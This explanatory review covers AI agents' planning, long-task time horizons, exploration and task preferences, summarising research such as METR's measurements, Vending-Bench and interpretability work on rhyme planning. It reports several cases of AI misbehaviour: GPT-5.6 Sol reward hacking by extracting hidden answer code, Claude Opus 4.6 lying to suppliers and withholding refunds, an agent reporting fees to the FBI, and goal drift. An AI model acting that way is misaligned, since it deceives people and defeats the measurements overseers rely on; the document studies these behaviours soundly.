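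Any valid plan counted as a success in this study, even if it was longer than necessary. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional programs still have a decisive advantage at that task. These programs also use far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds. The comparison does not include the leading models of late 2026.

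### Pairing a model with a checker

Before reasoning models appeared, the best way to get reliable plans from a language model was to have other software check them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general version of this approach in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In their design, a language model suggests plausible ideas that may be wrong, and works in a loop with programs that can guarantee correctness.

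1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. It also helps to convert the plan into the form that each checker needs.
3. The checkers test the plan. Some decide whether it is correct, for example whether every action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Others comment on style, and these may themselves be language models.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt. The feedback can be a bare instruction to try again, or it can list every fault.
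5. The model proposes another plan. The loop ends when all the checkers of correctness accept one or when the attempts run out.

People help write the rules for each domain and complete the description of each problem, but they take no part in the loop itself. Someone who keeps prompting a model until the answer looks right may be doing the planning themselves without noticing.

The proposal depends on the checker being separate from the model. Kambhampati and colleagues report experiments in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking a colouring than at producing one. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

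With an outside checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, performance rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. It reached only about 10% in the disguised Blocksworld. Rejecting bad plans doesn't help much if the model almost never proposes a good one.

Reasoning models propose better plans, so they gain more from checking. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview in the same kind of loop. Its score on the 110 long Blocksworld problems rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds. In Sokoban it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, and on travel-planning tasks from 10% to 65%. But the loop raised the cost of running the 55 Sokoban problems from $43 to $203.

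Some of this gain would come from extra attempts even if the model ignored the feedback. If o1-preview had a 23.6% chance of solving any long Blocksworld problem on each attempt, eight independent attempts would solve about 88% of them. The figure would be lower if some problems were harder than others. The actual 98.2% is higher, which suggests that the feedback helped. The same calculation for Sokoban gives 66%, above the 43.6% observed, so extra attempts alone could account for that gain. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, and Valmeekam and colleagues say they could not tell how the model used the feedback.

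The claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper no longer holds for these puzzles, since Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 245 valid plans without any feedback. Their argument about guarantees is still sound, because Gemini also failed on 115 problems, and only an outside check could show which plans were safe to carry out. Programming agents now use a similar check when they run a test suite and revise their code after a failure.

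Somebody has to be able to write the checker, though, which is straightforward for Blocksworld and possible for a trip's budget and dates, but not for whether a research plan will produce something useful. Real projects also break the assumptions of classical planning, because the starting point is partly unknown, actions have uncertain results, and the plan may have to remain usable through many hours of work and unexpected results.

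The puzzle also supplies the goal, so even solving all 360 problems would have shown only that a model can choose a method, the second of the four levels of self-direction.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A valid plan shows that the model's output was right, but not how the network arrived at it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have looked for planning there directly. It is natural to doubt that a language model plans, since it produces one token at a time and might choose each without regard to later ones.

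Even a short answer can require some looking ahead. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a discussion of research at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To write "An" instead of "A", the model has to anticipate the next word. The discussion quotes a description of this as "very, very small scale planning".

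Looking further ahead is useful when writing rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written toward it.

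Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. So the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the workings of the first using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one might respond to the word "rabbit" and another to a particular rhyming sound. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the final word.

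The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line by promoting features for making a comparison, which helped produce the word "like".

The second network only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the trace is a hypothesis about the model. The researchers tested it by changing the activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

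- When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".
- When they suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green", the probability of the last word changed only if they did this at the line break. The same change at other positions had no effect.
- When they activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. It usually rebuilt the line to fit. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

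These experiments are stronger evidence than the trace alone because they show that the features at the line break affect what the model writes. They also show that the model can adapt a whole line to an ending it would not otherwise have chosen. In one published example, the "rabbit" feature led the model to end a line with "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as its sound.

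Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan. They also say their tracing gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. The couplet shows that one model can plan this way, but it is poor evidence of how common such planning is.

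### Later tests of rhyme planning

Later researchers have tried to define planning inside a network more exactly. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes two requirements. The network must represent a future token at an earlier position, and that representation must influence the tokens in between. A model that only retrieves a rhyme when it reaches the last word of a line meets neither requirement.

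*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between information that researchers can read in a model's activity and information that the model uses. Suppose the first line of a rhyming poem ends in "fright". A simple classifier, called a probe, may be able to predict from the network's activity at the line break that the next line will end in "night". But that activity might have no effect on the next line. Researchers test this by replacing it with activity from a run with a different rhyme and checking whether the ending changes. Only this second test shows whether the model uses the information the probe detected.

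Models differ in the second test. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares two smaller open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line, where the model could plan the next rhyme. It is inactive after the second line, when the couplet is finished. Researchers can change Gemma's rhyme by intervening at the line break. Llama has a similar feature for the same rhyme, but it is not especially active at the line break, and interventions there do not change the rhyme. Both models can respond to the sound of a rhyme, so that ability alone is not evidence of planning.

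*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a mechanism much closer to improvisation. The models it examines begin the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active and cause the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. The sound stays active until the model writes a word that fits. The model therefore prepares for the rhyme a few words ahead, but it writes the first half of the line without planning a particular ending, so the ending can't have shaped that half.

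The best-supported conclusion is that some language models sometimes choose a rhyme a line ahead, while others choose it late or not at all. The difference isn't visible in their output, because all of them can write a couplet that rhymes.

The rhyme experiments show part of the looking ahead that Butlin associates with acting for reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku holds two candidate endings at once and adjusts earlier words to suit one of them. The experiments do not show it predicting how the world will respond to its actions and choosing between the results. The plan covers about seven words, and the prompt's request for a rhyme largely determines the model's goal. Nothing unexpected can happen between the line break and the last word, whereas a project plan has to change when an experiment fails or a source turns out to be wrong. Interpretability studies of a single line of verse do not test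 whether a model can keep to a project plan or revise it.

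## Staying on course over long tasks

An agent that works for hours has to notice its mistakes, recover from them and keep track of its goal. The most widely used measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure is broad because a model can fail a long task through lack of knowledge as well as poor self-guidance. Narrower experiments try to separate these causes.

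### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, from picking a shell script out of four file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies (8 hours). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
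2. Each agent attempts every task about eight times, and the researchers count each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are numbers fitted to the model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, a model succeeds at 67% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 33% of tasks twice as long.

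According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons. The table gives those estimates for the first five models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came later, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports its range.

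| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |

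The first five figures predate a correction METR made on 3 March 2026. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly determine the upper part of its curve, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less (METR, 2026). A 20% cut would still leave Claude Opus 4.5 above four hours, so the correction doesn't undo the general trend.

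The speed of that trend is less certain. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the larger suite and 109 days on the old one.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published a new suite with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued for some abilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Both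 accounts are second-hand, and a week on the new suite may not be comparable with 12 hours on the old one.

### Limits of the task suite

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take at least eight hours, and it estimated the rest. Its analysis in March suggested that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The choice of tasks also affects the measured horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min.

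When one task takes humans ten times as long as another, it is not always harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was within this 2-to-30-minute range.

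Newer models also exploit faults in the tests. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and counts such runs.

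Agents succeed less often at ordinary research work than a time horizon of a week might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on the company's research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data, with his own adjustments, that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about real work.

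Part of this discrepancy arises because METR times people who are new to a project. In a small test on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, a 40-hour METR task would take an insider about two to eight hours, the range in which OpenAI reports success rates of 35% to 46%. At the 50% level, the two sets of results would then be less contradictory than they look. The gap Naam finds at the 80% level is harder to explain this way because it is more than thirtyfold.

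### What the 80% horizon says about failure

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. To judge whether the gap between the two horizons is large, we need an assumption about how failures arise.

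The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, with time again measured by how long a person would need. The agent's chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance decays by half over a fixed period.

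1. With a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).
2. Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322h.
3. For h = 289 minutes, t is about 93 minutes.

METR's curve has Claude Opus 4.5 completing half of tasks that last 4 hours 49 minutes. At a constant failure rate, the model would then complete 80% of tasks lasting about 93 minutes, but METR's figure for that success rate is 27 minutes, less than a third as long. A constant failure rate would also imply 94% success on 27-minute tasks, rather than 80%. The model did better on long tasks than its record on short ones would predict. An agent with a constant failure rate that completed 80% of 27-minute tasks would complete only about 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes.

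The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that lacks a skill needed for a 20-minute task will fail however steadily it works. Another possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the difficult opening of a task. Success rates for whole tasks can't distinguish these explanations, though the GPT-5 example favours the first.

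The statistical method also widens the gap. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR (2026) cautions that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Other reasonable curves for recent models lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If the largest changes both applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes and Ord's model would predict 60. The two changes may not occur together, but because they could, its estimated 80% horizon of 27 minutes is weak evidence against a constant failure rate.

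### Running a vending machine

Most of METR's tasks have a definite end, whereas *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep a simple business going. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and directs a second agent that fills the machine. None of these jobs is difficult, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than fits in the context window, so the agent has tools for keeping notes.

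Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. A typical collapse began with a small mistake, in which the model acted as if an order had arrived when it had not, tried to stock the vending machine, and misinterpreted the resulting error. In one run, it decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

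Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these collapses and when the context window filled up, so forgetting alone does not explain them. The model failed to check a mistaken belief and based further actions on it, much as Ross's driving network left the track after a small error.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a harder version that simulates a full year and includes dishonest suppliers. In February 2026 it reported an average final balance of about $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, up from $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier. These amounts are not comparable with the original scores, but they show that strong models can now run the simulated business for a year at a profit. Andon Labs also found that Claude Opus 4.6, whose prompt told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, lied to suppliers and withheld refunds it had promised.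 The company has also put models in charge of real shops, where customers can interfere.

### Goal drift and unused ability

The vending-machine agent usually kept its goal but lost track of the facts. Goal drift is a different failure, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal itself. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt assigned a goal, and the environment then pushed the agent toward a competing one. In some runs, the agent also pursued another goal for a long period before it had to return to its main one.

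Every model drifted from its goal to some extent. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting scaffold, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context, so an agent with a long record of pursuing profit tended to keep pursuing it regardless of its instructions.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same simulation and found them largely resistant to direct pressure. But many drifted when they started from the transcript of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This matters when one agent takes over another's work, because even a model that resists direct pressure may continue the earlier agent's drift.

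An agent can also keep its goal but put too little effort into it, which the MEG score can't distinguish from a lack of ability. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by first testing the abilities that a task needs. In one environment the model builds towers from blocks whose heights it can measure only inexactly. The researchers test how well it measures blocks when that is the whole task, then predict how well it would build if it used this skill fully. The score is

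(actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result)

Suppose random choices would earn 20 points and a model's abilities should earn it 80. If the model earns 50, its score is 0.5, because it gained 30 of the 60 points that its abilities should add over chance. A weak model can score 1 by doing everything it is capable of.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" measures how fully models use their abilities toward a given goal. It tests a model on the separate steps of a task, uses the results to predict how well the model could do on the whole task, and compares its actual performance with that prediction. A score of 1 means the model did as well as predicted, and most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored lower. For example, a model that takes several measurements when asked only for a height may take fewer when the height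 is a step toward building a tower. Encouraging prompts helped only moderately. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they reflect a general trait of the model. However, the prediction assumes that the separate tests cover every ability the whole task requires. If combining the steps is itself a skill, a low score may reflect a lack of that skill rather than a lack of effort.

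### Longer reasoning and incoherence

A model that fails repeatedly may be making the same mistake each time or a different one. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), researchers working with Anthropic measured the difference by giving models the same problem many times. They divided the error into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from run to run:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

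A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors scatter around the right answer scores close to 1. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about the model's own goals.

Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning or took more actions. Hard problems tend to require more reasoning, which alone could explain the pattern, but longer attempts at the same problem were also more incoherent. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were no more coherent and sometimes less so.

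The result suggests that agents failing late in a long task will more often act erratically than steadily pursue a wrong goal. Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The measure also doesn't capture how often a model fails, so a newer model can complete far more tasks than an older one while its remaining errors are more random.

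### Correcting its own mistakes

In 2023, models generally could not catch these failures by reviewing their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to solve a problem, look for faults in the solution and answer again. GPT-4's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This is outside feedback, like that from the checkers that improved plans in Blocksworld.

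Training can improve a model's ability to correct its own mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first attempt. Before this training, a second attempt lowered the model's score on competition mathematics by 11.2 percentage points; afterwards, it raised the score by 4.4 points. Reasoning training can have a similar effect, even though it doesn't reward the correction itself.

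Models may already have part of the ability to correct themselves before reasoning training. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same errors in either a user's message or the model's own answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the models missed an average of 64.5% of errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut these failures by 89.3%. Reasoning training may therefore work partly by teaching a model when to stop and check its work.

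Agents show the same change. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite even, since o1 solved more of the easy tasks and its failures came from harder ones. An agent that recognises a failed approach must still find another, and later models have still had trouble changing direction on open-ended research projects.

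### What agents do with more time

If an agent corrects itself well, extra time should keep improving its work. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing agents with people on *RE-Bench*, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster or training a better model within a limit. They collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Each problem has a continuous score, with 0 for the starting solution and 1 for a strong reference solution.

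With two hours in total, the best agents, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and at 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested ideas very quickly, but the experts gained more from each additional hour. The researchers could divide an agent's time into many short attempts and keep the best, so some of its improvement came from repeated attempts rather than from building on earlier work.

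Newer models often match or beat the average expert on several of these problems. METR counts a run as a success if it matches the average score of people who worked for about eight hours. On four of the five public RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100% of runs on three of those four tasks and 86% on the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks.

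The same pattern appears on harder problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors put in about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. Six models received up to $10,000 per run to improve on an entry that people had already optimised heavily. METR's estimates of the budget at which a person becomes the cheaper choice ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The two human contributors whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

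## Experiments on exploration and task preference

Looking for a better approach usually means spending some time on ideas that fail. Researchers call this exploration, which means trying an uncertain option to learn about it, even when a familiar one would probably give a better immediate result. Exploitation means using what is already known. Researchers can measure how well a language model balances the two in small games with fixed rules. In other experiments, they offer a model pairs of tasks and record which it picks, to see whether its preferences are stable.

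### Premature commitment in the bandit problem

The standard test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a player presses one of K buttons. Button a gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability μₐ and 0 otherwise. The player doesn't know these probabilities and sees only the reward of the button it presses, so it can learn about the others only by using up rounds to try them.

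Suppose one of five buttons gives a reward 60% of the time and the other four give one 40% of the time. A greedy player tries each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average reward so far.

1. The best button pays nothing on its only trial with probability 0.4.
2. At least one of the other four pays on its trial with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87.
3. Both happen in 0.4 × 0.87 ≈ 35% of games. The best button then has an average of 0 and some other button has an average of 1.
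4. The other button's average may fall later, but it can never get back to 0. The greedy player therefore never presses the best button again.

This mistake lowers the total score by about 19 points over 100 rounds, or 0.2 for each of the 95 rounds after the trials. Playing longer doesn't help. Better algorithms keep returning to buttons they have tried only a few times. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus to each button's average, and the bonus shrinks as that button is pressed more often. Thompson sampling presses each button with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

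Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this five-button game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompt described the game and listed what had happened so far. With the most basic prompt, in more than 60% of its 20 games of 500 rounds, GPT-4 committed early and never pressed the best button after the opening.

The researchers then varied the prompt in several ways, and only one version led to good exploration. It included a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, a reminder to reason step by step, and, in place of the raw history, a summary of how often GPT-4 had pressed each button and the average reward from each. The table compares this version with others over 200 rounds. A reward of 0 means always pressing a worse button, and 1 means always pressing the best.

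| Player | Games with no press of the best button in the second half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.59 |
| Greedy | 47% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, hint and reasoning, raw history | 12% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, hint and reasoning, summarised history | 3% | 0.54 |

The successful arrangement earned less than the greedy player. Krishnamurthy and colleagues still count it as a success, because rewards over so few rounds are noisy and a player that keeps trying the best button should come out ahead in a longer game. The evidence for the summary itself is thin. GPT-4 played only 40 games each way, so 12% and 3% represent about five games and one game. Ordinary software calculated the averages, so the success is partly due to the scaffold. The researchers point out that there may be no simple summary to supply when there are many options or when an option's value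 depends on the situation.

GPT-4 could also explore too much. When prompted to give a probability for each button instead of a single choice, it kept pressing all five about equally often and made little use of what it had learned.

### Exploration in newer models

According to the review of earlier work in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), fine-tuning improves exploration, and having a model carry out a classical exploration algorithm can work much better than prompting alone.

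The problem persists in newer models. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), in a version that includes OpenAI's GPT-5.2, found that models could pick the best action from a history of results on small tasks, but did worse on moderately sized ones. They were more useful for suggesting actions to try. When the actions were pieces of text, having a model propose candidates and a conventional bandit algorithm choose among them worked far better than a baseline with no language model.

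*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used games with two buttons. In one game, both buttons gave a reward 25% of the time. In the other, one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. The models learned slowly from their rewards and chose almost deterministically in both games. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, mainly changed how the behaviour looked and left the strategy the same. The first game is evidence of rigidity but not of any loss from it, since both buttons gave the same average reward.

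A model may also write that it is exploring when it isn't, so its stated intention to try something new is poor evidence that it will. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their chains of thought. A second model rated the intention to explore from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared these ratings with the actions that followed. The ratings had no correlation with how rare an action was or how much it differed from earlier ones, and only a weak correlation with how far it widened the range of options covered. Reasoning also made the models stay closer to their earlier choices. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. Part of the difficulty may therefore be identifying where evidence is missing.

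### Little Alchemy 2

The buttons in a bandit task have no meaning, so a player can't guess which ones are promising. Real exploration often starts with such guesses. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied this kind of exploration with the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) produce anything, so picking combinations at random rarely works.

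In 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9. People found 42 within their first 500 attempts, but 90% of the 29,493 people stopped before then, and the average player made about 159 attempts. Over all their attempts, people found 0.32 elements per attempt, close to o1's 0.35, though o1 had to sustain its rate for longer in a game where discoveries get harder over time. GPT-4o did worse than its total suggests, since it had about three times as many attempts as the average person.

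Pan and colleagues distinguish two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, which is high for elements the player has seldom used:

Uₑ = √(log T / (tₑ + 1))

Here T is the number of attempts so far and tₑ is how often the player has used element e. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores 2.1 and one it has used nine times scores 0.7. The other reason is empowerment, which is high for elements likely to open up many further combinations. "Human" leads to 83 new elements in this game and "alien" to one, so a good player should value "human" more even if it has used both equally often.

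People considered both uncertainty and empowerment when choosing. GPT-4o and the Llama models chose mainly by uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the other models try more unfamiliar elements but did not increase their use of empowerment.

To find out why, the researchers examined the layers through which the larger Llama model processes text in sequence. Features related to uncertainty and to the final choice were strongest in the first two layers, while the feature most related to empowerment appeared at layer 72. The researchers conclude that the model decides before taking empowerment into account, hence "too fast" in their title. But switching off the layer-72 feature reduced the model's use of empowerment even further, so the model can't have completely settled its choice by layer 2. The early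 features may only record which elements the model has used recently, which would also predict its next choice.

It is also unclear how much of o1's success came from exploring. Players have published lists of the game's combinations online, and o1 may have memorized some of them. A version with disguised names, like the one in PlanBench, would help separate memory from exploration, although it would also remove the meanings that make good guesses possible.

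### Choosing between two tasks

Unlike these games, which give the player a goal, task-preference experiments set no goal and record what the model chooses to do. Anthropic reported one such experiment in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (a developer's account of the tests it ran on a model before release).

The researchers wrote tasks that varied in difficulty, likely impact, topic and type. They added "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing". They showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Each task had an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rose when the model chose that task and fell when it chose the other. After 75 rounds, the researchers used the average rating of the opt-out tasks as a neutral baseline.

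Harm affected Claude Opus 4's task preferences the most. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% were rated below the baseline, compared with 7.9% of those with a positive impact. The highest-rated tasks included designing a cheap water filter and inventing a deep-sea creature, and the lowest-rated included engineering a lethal virus. The model also preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones and weakly preferred easier tasks, but it had no consistent preference between topics.

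The baseline was itself one of the options, "Do nothing", and training that rewards helpful answers could make that option unattractive. Nearly every harmless task would then rank above it. The ranking of tasks is therefore more informative than the share of tasks above the baseline.

In a second experiment in the same card, Claude Opus 4 talked with 850 simulated users, played by another copy of Claude, and could end the conversation at any time. It most often ended conversations that involved requests for harmful or sexual content or violations of privacy, and seldom ended those about programming or legal questions. Because the two experiments agree, the aversion to harm is less likely to have come from the pairwise format.

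The pattern for difficulty has changed in later models. *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a comparison of 3,600 tasks in which helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of choice across all the models tested. Mythos Preview had the strongest correlation with difficulty and was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that allowed more agency. The notes say it favoured complex tasks with room for autonomous exploration. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, finds few surprises in the welfare assessment for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. The aversion to harm has been steadier across these models than the preferences about difficulty and style.

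### Coherent rankings in *Utility Engineering*

Choices can be frequent and still contradict one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for consistency with 500 possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The model saw two at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

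P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

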